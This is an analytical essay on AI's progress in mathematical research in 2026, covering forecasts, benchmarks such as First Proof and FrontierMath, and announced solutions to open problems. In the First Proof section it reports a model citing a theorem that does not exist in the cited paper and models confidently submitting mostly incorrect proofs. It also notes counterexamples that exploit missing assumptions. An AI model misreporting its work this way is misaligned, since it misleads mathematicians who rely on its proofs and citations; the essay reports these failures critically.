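Mathematicians have begun collaborating with AI. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI. In 6% of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may have become more willing to admit using AI, but that probably doesn't fully explain a sixfold rise in four months.

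Nobody yet knows how short this period will be. People still improve on what AI produces. After an AI system disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in May 2026, the mathematician Will Sawin found a better proof. But AI has solved ten of the 49 problems on Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems, five of them without human help.

### One or two per cent of Erdős problems

In January 2026, Tao gave a more precise estimate that current AI tools could solve about one to two per cent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Earlier that month, GPT-5.2 Pro had proved a version of problem 728 more or less by itself. Another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and fixed some minor errors.

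Tao pointed out that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. An automated system can try hundreds of obscure problems and solve the few that have simple solutions. For harder problems, people still had to plan the strategy, while the model handled key calculations or parts of the proof.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who works with Google DeepMind, described a similar advantage in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He and his colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. He thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed a day or two for each, often without expertise in the field.

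There were about 700 open Erdős problems, so Tao's estimate amounts to between 7 and 14 problems. Yang-Hui He credits Aristotle and DeepMind's Aletheia with resolving 13, which is within that range. However, counts like this can be too high, because AI has several times "solved" a problem that was listed as open but already had a published solution.

Tao's estimate covered only the tools available in January, and he did not say how fast the share would grow. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 3% on FrontierMath Erdős doesn't measure that growth, because Thomas Bloom selected those 68 problems for their significance, while Tao was thinking of neglected problems with easy solutions.

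### Litt's argument for uneven progress

Litt made a detailed case for caution in an interview that Epoch AI published on 29 January 2026. He thought AI could remain strong in some kinds of mathematics and weak in others for a long time. Models were already better than he was at proving inequalities, where they can explore examples by writing programs. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added one or two steps of reasoning.

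Litt argued that the same question can test different things in people and in models. Someone working on a hard problem may need a lot of reasoning to realise that a certain intermediate result could be true, and then to prove it or track it down. A model may already have memorised the result from the literature. Litt thought that any person who scored as well as the models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, but that the models were not.

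Epoch AI had some evidence for this view. Each FrontierMath problem has ratings for how much background knowledge, careful execution and creativity it needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more knowledge or execution, but its results did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. The models' wide knowledge may have let them avoid the creative step. But the ratings may also be poor measures of creativity, in which case the lack of correlation is weak evidence.

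Research also requires skills that problems with checkable answers barely test. Mathematicians choose questions, introduce definitions and build theories, often over many years. Litt came across one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using a result that others had proved only in 2023. He described getting to know a new mathematical object by playing with it for months, and doubted that a model could do this without further training.

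Finding out whether an idea is good can also take a long time. In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with Tao, Dwarkesh gives the example of astronomy, where a better theory can at first make worse predictions than the one it replaces. An AI trained on quickly checkable results might abandon such a theory too early.

Litt thought the biggest obstacle was the length of the work. No model could do a task that takes a person six months. He expected AI to become good at research at about the same time as it became good at other long jobs, and he did not think mathematics needed anything special.

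### What 2026 refuted

Long tasks were less of a barrier than Litt thought. OpenAI could run thousands of agents at once on the Navier–Stokes proof, so no single model had to work on it for months. Litt had doubted that many copies of similar models could replace the variety of approaches found among mathematicians, but they were enough for this problem.

AI's successes were also spread more widely across subjects than he expected. Yang-Hui He sees no clear pattern in the kinds of problem AI solved during the summer, which included an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Most of the problems that people gave AI came from combinatorics and number theory, but he attributes this to those people's interests and to the convenient lists of problems in those fields.

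In the January interview, Litt picked out two unsolved problems from Epoch AI's planned list as hard and interesting. One was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, which he thought mathematicians could solve with a very large, coordinated effort. The other concerned new ways of proving that certain constants are irrational. By the autumn, AI had helped solve the M23 problem and a problem on irrationality proofs.

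Litt's point about benchmarks has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but hardly any of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. He wrongly expected models to take much longer to solve any of the most famous open problems.

The events of 2026 gave little evidence about whether AI can choose good questions or build theories. The closest example of an AI conjecture may be "murmurations", an unexpected pattern in data about elliptic curves that Yang-Hui He and three colleagues found with machine learning. Number theorists are still working on the pattern, but it doesn't pass the Birch Test because the researchers guided the search too closely. The lack of other examples doesn't show that AI is incapable of such work, because companies have no automatic way to reward a model for a good question, as they do for a correct proof.

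### The bet on research papers

Litt made a public bet with Besiroglu in March 2025. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. It must also be able to do this regularly, so one lucky counterexample to a famous conjecture would not count. Litt decides the outcome.

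He gave Besiroglu three-to-one odds, which are fair if AI has a 25% chance of succeeding. The table compares his view with the Manifold price.

| Date | Litt | Manifold traders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25% | – |
| October 2025 | – | 63% |
| December 2025 | – | 56% |
| January 2026 | about 25%, perhaps a little higher | – |
| February 2026 | expects to lose | – |
| April 2026 | – | 63% |

Litt announced his change of mind in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He wrote that he had misjudged even what existing models could do. The essay followed the first round of First Proof, in which mathematicians challenged AI to prove ten results from their unpublished papers. AI systems at least partly solved as many as eight. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt said this was better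 than he had expected, though the models had also produced thousands of pages of "garbage".

Therefore, at least four months before Litt himself thought he would probably lose the bet, the traders already thought so. They may have been right, but the bet tests cost and reliability as well as ability. A company that solves a famous problem by running thousands of agents has not shown that it can produce *Annals*-quality papers for $100,000 each.

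Ajeya Cotra may also have been too cautious. That January, she predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she writes that by the summer she considered this prediction clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Mathematicians and forecasters on the same problems

In a July 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. In January 2026 he gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove it within ten years. He gave it some chance because André Weil had proved a similar statement about curves in the 1940s, which suggests what a proof should look like, but nobody knew how to transfer some of the steps to the integers.

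Litt predicted that AI would solve no Millennium Prize Problem by itself in the ten years to January 2036. This is hard to compare with LEAP's forecasts, which give the probability of an AI-assisted solution. A straight line between the experts' medians for 2030 and 2040 gives about a 40% chance of one by January 2036. Because that is below 50%, a typical panellist asked for the most likely number of solutions by then would also have answered zero.

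Litt was probably more pessimistic than the panel, however. He gave AI only a 25% chance of producing high-quality research within about five years, and thought most of that probability was for research that did not involve solving Millennium problems. Knowing the mathematics may even have made his forecast worse, because he could see which ideas were missing from each proof, while most of the panel had to rely on general trends in AI.

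Yang-Hui He writes that from January 2026 he had been telling people to expect a Navier–Stokes solution from DeepMind by the end of the year, because he knew that leading experts were working with the company. He was right about the problem and the year, but wrong about the company. Traders in a small Manifold market had given the DeepMind project a 22% chance. He wrote this account after the event, though, and people are more likely to mention their successful predictions than their failures.

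In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy made one of the boldest early forecasts, that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. He based it on little more than the fact that they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Yang-Hui He remembers that colleagues took the forecast as a joke, and he now considers it conservative. Forecasters were still sceptical in September 2025. Traders in the Manifold market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* gave an 18% chance that AI would be able to solve any problem that a team of Fields medallists could, provided that human-level general AI did not arrive first.

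These examples cannot show whether mathematicians or forecasters are better at predicting AI. Epoch AI interviewed only four people for the FrontierMath launch, and journalists often quote the same few mathematicians, especially those who comment publicly on AI. The quotations also leave out most of the speakers' uncertainty. Litt's record looks poor partly because he gave probabilities and dates, while someone who said "sooner or later" could hardly be proved wrong.

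### Changes of mind

Yang-Hui He changed his views almost as much as Litt did. In a 2024 review, he described language models as the least mature of three ways AI could help mathematicians, behind formal proof and the search for patterns in data. He now thinks language models have absorbed the other two. As recently as July 2025, he was telling audiences that AI was about as good at mathematics as Tao had been at twelve.

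On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Shortly afterwards Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, told Yang-Hui He over lunch, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." For years Wiles had calmly met his colleague's enthusiasm about AI with counterexamples. Tao, long a prominent supporter of AI in mathematics, said in a recent talk that "we have to slow down". Neither man gave a new date in these remarks, but both evidently take the near-term effects of AI very seriously.

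Litt was more cheerful in the spring, before the largest results. He expected to be doing the best work of his life in five years, with much better tools, because he sees his job as understanding mathematics and not just proving theorems. Yang-Hui He joked in 2025 that mathematics might resemble the humanities in the far future, with scholars discussing finished works as they discuss Shakespeare or Plato. In 2026 he wrote that this no longer seemed so far away.

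## Tests built from unpublished and unsolved problems

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 but scored only 3% on the open conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős. Forecasters interested in research therefore needed tests that were closer to it than problems with known answers. During 2026, several groups built tests from problems whose solutions were unpublished or unknown.

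### What announced solutions leave out

By the summer of 2026, AI companies had announced solutions to several open problems. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a paper for that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao objected that most such evidence did not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom divide his criticism into four objections and add one of their own, which is listed last below.

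- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often keep the number of attempts and the computing cost to themselves.
- Outsiders cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the system.
- Part of a solution may already have been in the literature.
- Nobody runs different models on the same problems, so it is unclear which models could have solved them, or since when.

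Unreported failures matter most to a forecaster, because ten announced solutions could come from 20 attempted problems (a 50% success rate) or from 2,000 (0.5%).

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the usual way of designing reasoning benchmarks was obsolete. It advised test writers to give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and problems that human experts still do better than AI. Epoch AI's staff tried adding pictures by photographing the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asking which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. In mathematics, a test without easy marking needs people to referee full proofs, as they do for journals. A test can also go beyond what human experts have done by asking for results that no person has found, which a computer can sometimes still check.

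### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof in February 2026. According to Howlett (2026) in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, they were frustrated by AI companies that claimed to have proved results but didn't show how. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had already written proofs of up to five pages, which they kept encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

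According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, two of which were correct. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and estimated that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It later raised the estimate to six, but mathematicians soon found a possible gap in at least one of them.

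Several of Tao's objections applied to this round, even though the problems were new. OpenAI said that for some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, although the rules did not allow mathematical help. Nobody formally marked the entries, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences said some were nearly impossible to check. A forecast of the round's best score therefore could not have been compared with an agreed result.

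The organisers ran the second round themselves and turned down offers to test companies' internal models. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. One was GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions, meaning any mathematical gap was so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction.

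In October, First Proof (2026) reported on a third round, with proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct answers for all five systems.

| System | June: passed | June: cost | October: correct | October: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |
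| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | 9 | $1,888 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | $4,799 | – | – |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | $1,014 | – | – |
| MerLean | – | – | 4 | – |
| Anthropic's Siege | – | – | 3 | – |
| Humanize | – | – | 0 | about $2,000 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one of the June problems because of a technical fault. GPT-5.5 Pro, its main base model, solved that problem, so ProofCouncil might well have scored seven without the fault. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, which seems to count the missed June problem as solved by ProofCouncil.

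Ten problems are too few to measure a trend. The standard error of the difference between five and seven correct answers out of ten is

√(0.5 × 0.5/10 + 0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.21,

so a gain of 20 percentage points is about what luck alone could produce. The problems also change between rounds. Before the June test, authors tried their candidate problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten that the organisers used. If organisers keep choosing problems that current models fail, scores could stay flat while the models improve.

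The harness greatly affects results. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a base model of both ProofCouncil and MerLean. The model solved seven problems on its own, while ProofCouncil solved nine at about 52 times the cost and MerLean solved four.

The scoring rule also affects the ranking. In October, referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. Siege answered five of the ten problems and got three right, while MerLean answered all ten and got four right. If every answer had scored exactly 1 or −1, Siege would have finished ahead, with 1 point to MerLean's −2.

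### Human effort as a guide to difficulty

Before the June test, the people who wrote the problems described how hard each had been for them. The table compares some of their accounts with the results.

| Field of the problem | Authors' time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
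| Stochastic differential equations | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | 4–5 months, including related work | 2 of 3 |

Two systems solved the lattice problem almost flawlessly, although it had taken the most human effort. None made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken people much less time, so ranking the problems by human effort would have misled a forecaster. In its attempt at the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

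Similar published work seems to have helped more. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting its author's published proof of a related result, and two of them did not cite the proof. Keeping the solution unpublished therefore only partly answers Tao's objection about the literature. But the systems also found some new arguments. ProofCouncil's solution to the problem on stochastic differential equations differed from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

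Sam Payne and Jidong Wang forecast how an advanced AI system would do on their problem about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors. They gave the system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and construction, and a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying it. No system passed, though referees thought one proof could be repaired with substantial work. The forecasts were close to even odds, so the result on one problem is only weak evidence of how accurate they were.

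### SOOHAK

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses automatic marking but has many more new questions. Of its 439 problems, 340 are at graduate or near-research level. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 30.4%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.4%.

The paper appeared in May 2026, but the best models it tested dated from 2025. The same two models had scored 38% and 27% on the uncorrected version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, so SOOHAK's harder problems were only slightly harder for them than that benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June, so the 30% was already a poor guide to what the newest models could do. Even the older models had collectively solved 216 of the 340 problems (64%) at least once in three attempts each.

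Scores for open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also hard to compare with those of other models. A question from the main group of contributors entered the harder set only if a panel of open-weight models had failed it. The panel included GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, which scored 11% and 8% on the finished set. This selection probably lowered their scores more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

The other 99 questions have no valid answer. Son and colleagues took them from submissions they had rejected for containing contradictions, missing assumptions or lacking a unique solution. A model earns the point only if it identifies the flaw. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored highest, at 49.5%, but solved less than 10% of the harder valid problems. Recognising flawed questions is thus a partly separate skill from solving problems, and it is useful in research, where a conjecture may be false or badly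 stated.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI launched a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026. AI had already solved some Erdős problems, but Epoch AI found it difficult to judge how significant those problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. Mathematicians therefore rated the importance of each problem in the new benchmark in advance.

A solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs per problem, with up to one million output tokens per run and access to web search. A mathematician must confirm a solution before it counts towards the main score.

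The first official solution came in March, for a Ramsey-type problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Will Brian and Paul Larson stated the conjecture in 2019 and tried several times to prove it without success. Brian had rated it "Moderately Interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal.

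In July Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It had removed another in March for a similar reason, after an AI produced a solution. Both decisions may be right, but a problem can easily look less important once someone has solved it. If organisers mainly remove solved problems, the success rate will be too low.

It can also be hard to decide whether to credit a solution to humans or AI. In August, Epoch AI counted one problem as solved by humans because the people who solved it could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with a different problem, solved by three people and Claude. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label and recommended counting such cases as AI solutions when there are only two categories. These changes in labeling could have made a forecast of how many problems AI would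 solve more accurate even if no more problems had been solved.

The highest achievable score on the benchmark is also unknown. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect solver might score only 60–90%. The ten problems that AI had solved by autumn could therefore be as much as a third of the solvable ones.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Most open problems require a general proof rather than an object that a short program can check. FrontierMath Erdős covers such problems by requiring every solution to be written in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, chose the benchmark's 68 problems from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath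 Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program checks that the proof is complete and that the model has not altered the statement of the problem.

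GPT-6 Astra's 3% came from solving two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All five models tried the same problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved those two in all ten of its attempts at them. This is better evidence of a real difference than the same scores on different sets of problems, which could easily be luck.

Even this simple score depended on a decision about which results to count. GPT-6 Astra had no published price at the time, so Epoch AI used an older model's price and unintentionally allowed nearly twice the spending limit. During the run, GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture at a true cost of $405. Epoch AI did not count this result, which would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

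### From two solutions to seventeen

Epoch AI's list showed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That total includes all solutions, with or without AI, whereas the 3% is one model's result from one attempt on a small budget.

Three of the additional solutions came from Epoch AI's further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some of which had larger budgets. The table includes all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the five problems it solved.

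| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

No solution to the last three problems cost less than $300, so the official limit would have excluded them all. If the limit had been $700, the success rates in the table suggest that a single attempt at each problem would have solved about

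1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 2.9

problems on average. More money therefore helps, but slowly. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and solved only three more problems.

Better models or methods probably contributed a good deal to the other twelve solutions, which repeated attempts do not explain either. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the problems that GPT-6 Astra had not solved, about three each, and none succeeded. Many of the twelve solutions came from OpenAI's large release of proofs in October. AI companies can use models that outsiders cannot test, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem, and can spend far more than $300.

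Requiring a Lean proof also lowers the official score. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could find a correct argument for $200 and then run out of money while formalising it. Outside the benchmark, someone can write the ordinary proof first and formalise it later with a separate budget. Nobody has published a run of the same problems without the Lean requirement, so the requirement's effect is hard to separate from that of stronger models.

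The 3% figure helps predict what a researcher would get from one inexpensive attempt at a hard problem. The 17 solutions are better evidence of how soon famous conjectures will be resolved, since only one of many attempts by many groups has to succeed.

However, Tao's objection about unreported failures applies to the larger figure. Adamczewski and Bloom can give a success rate, a cost and a fair comparison of models because they ran every attempt themselves, without human guidance. Choosing open problems also prevents a model from copying a complete solution. None of this applies to the full list of 17, because nobody knows how many outside attempts failed. Disclosure can also be partial. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for the October release, OpenAI solved 372 of about 4,000 problems but published its prompts for only ten proofs.

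Even a controlled test cannot show how original a solution is. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solving a famous problem may require only a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts may take a long time to recognise this.

### A random sample of conjectures

Another way to avoid selective reporting is to choose conjectures at random. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and gave them to OpenAI models in up to three rounds, using a stronger model each time. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the sample. A second copy of the model accepted 84% of these solutions, or slightly over half the sample. Running a conjecture through all three rounds typically cost about $3.

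No experts checked the answers, so these figures are closer to an upper estimate. The models' success was also less impressive than it sounds, because roughly 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds were standard objects that a specialist would try immediately. Some counterexamples exploited a missing assumption, for instance by using the trivial group, which has only one element. Whoever posed such a conjecture had probably meant to exclude that case, so the model had corrected the wording without settling the intended question.

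A forecast that "AI will solve open conjectures" therefore means little without a rule for choosing the conjectures. Over a few months of 2026, models from the same company apparently solved about 50% of randomly chosen recent conjectures and 3% of Bloom's selection, though the standards of proof were very different.

### Can one fit a trend?

One can fit a straight line to the log-odds of FrontierMath scores, but this does not work when a score is zero, because the log-odds are then minus infinity. A score of zero is also consistent with many true success rates. A model that solves 1% of such problems on average has a 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 50% chance of solving none of 68, and one that solves 0.1% has a 93% chance.

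The choice between those two rates changes the forecast considerably. Suppose one of them was Claude Fable 5's true success rate in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's true rate three months later was 2/68.

| Assumed rate in June | Rise in log-odds by September | Predicted date of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | June 2027 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | December 2026 |

Both forecasts fit the published scores. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is also uncertain, since two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with anything from about 0.4% to 10%. A curve fitted to these results would mostly reflect the forecaster's assumptions.

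The problems are not fully independent, so the score could also jump. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of integers whose pairwise sums are all different. One insight might solve all seven and add 10 percentage points. Three more are competing conjectures that the plane needs 5, 6 or 7 colours if no two points one unit apart can share a colour. Determining the number would settle all three and add 4.4 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's total score.

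Partial success is more informative than the official score at this stage. GPT-6 Astra solved five problems at least once, and in 2025 and early 2026 the number of problems that any model had ever solved was a good predictor of the next Tier 4 record. The same pattern here would suggest a next score of about 7%. First Proof's referees provide another early signal when they rate a failed proof as repairable. A benchmark that mixed easy, moderate and very hard conjectures would help even more, because its score would rise sooner and more gradually.

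### When a solved problem stops being useful

A published solution can leak into later models' training data, as the answers to older benchmarks probably did. A model that can search the web, as in FrontierMath: Open Problems, may find the solution without being trained on it. SOOHAK will have the same problem after its planned public release in late 2026.

First Proof avoids this by using new problems in each round, so results from different rounds aren't directly comparable. Testing older models on each new set would link the rounds, but every additional proof needs two or three expert referees.

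For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. As of 29 October it had not needed to do this, because no model it had tested had a published training cutoff later than June 2026. Failures will still be informative, because a model that cannot solve a problem with a published solution is unlikely to be better than one that solved it unaided.

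However, the exclusions will make progress harder to follow. Removing the 17 problems solved by October would leave 51, probably including most of the hardest. Both of GPT-6 Astra's official solutions would no longer count, and all five models tested in September would score zero.

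## The open problems solved in 2026, set against the forecasts

In January 2026, Daniel Litt put the chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at 15%. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with the company's Claude model. Spread evenly over the decade, Litt's 15% comes to just over 1% for the ten months before the release.

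The proof came at the end of six months in which AI systems also solved another Millennium Prize Problem, Navier–Stokes, and hundreds of less famous questions. Terence Tao had roughly predicted such a period in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from late 2025. He expected AI to work through thousands of conjectures "in the next few years" and suddenly solve a great many, including a few well-known ones. OpenAI did much the same in October 2026, but it solved hundreds of problems, not thousands.

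### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The first major result came on 20 May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model constructed arrangements with far more such pairs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

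On 19 July, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Mathematicians had checked the counterexample in Lean by the next morning. It disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

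OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August, with new results that an internal version of Astra had produced on ten problems. No one had made progress on the main question of any of these problems for at least a decade. The last column of the table shows which ones Claude Fable also solved once people asked it to, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

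| Problem | What Astra proved | Fable too? |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | A tighter upper bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space | – |
| Binary and spherical codes | Much tighter limits on how many codewords can stay a given distance apart | – |
| Non-sofic groups | Finite permutations cannot approximate every infinite group | Yes |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Different groups of a certain kind can produce the same algebra of operators | Yes |
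| Arithmetic circuits | Any formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, needs a size of at least about *n*⁴/log *n* | Yes |
| Quantum parallel repetition | Players who cannot always win a quantum game have an exponentially small chance of winning many copies at once | Yes |
| Closest vector problem | Even finding a grid point roughly nearest to a given point is hard | Yes |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it | Yes |
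| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | With more colours, the largest network one can colour without a single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially | – |
| Extremal number conjectures | Answers to two questions about how many links a network can have without containing certain patterns | – |

The Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's agents wrote the proof, but staff guided the search. OpenAI says staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group of agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, then gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. Forecast questions that require an AI to work independently may therefore need a ruling on whether this help is allowed.

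The proof also relied on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who had built singular fluid flows by combining infinitely many smooth layers. Their method still needed an irregular force, and the remaining task was to make that force smooth.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on hundreds of problems. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros in a whole strip where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Another shows that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at most about *n*^2.25 operations. A third proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find.

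The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, have real part 1/2, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. Alpöge's Lean proof has about 17 million lines, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he does not yet understand all of the proof.

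### The October release as data

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the success rate is 372/4,000, or about 9.3%. With so many problems, the standard error is only about half a percentage point, so most of the uncertainty is about what was counted to get the two numbers.

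The 372 groups include partial solutions, such as the October result on the zeta function, which left the Riemann hypothesis open. One group may also settle several of the 4,000 problems. The share of problems that the model solved completely could therefore be below or above 9%.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the solved problems, or 3.2% of those posed, had Lean proofs at release. Two weeks later, allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* put the number of formally verified results at about 300, or 7.5%. Few of the other papers seem to have failed, since thezvi (2026) counts three withdrawals out of 722.

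Google DeepMind had published two comparable success rates earlier in the year. In January, its researchers tried 700 Erdős problems listed as open and solved four (0.6%). They also found forgotten published solutions to nine more, so without a literature search the success rate would have looked three times as high. In May, another DeepMind team solved nine of 353 (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem.

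The rates of 0.6%, 2.5% and 9.3% come from three different lists of problems, so they may not show rapid growth. The May team, for example, tried only problems already written in formal logic. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the difficulty of its 4,000 problems with that of the Erdős problems, because the company has not released the ones its model failed to solve.

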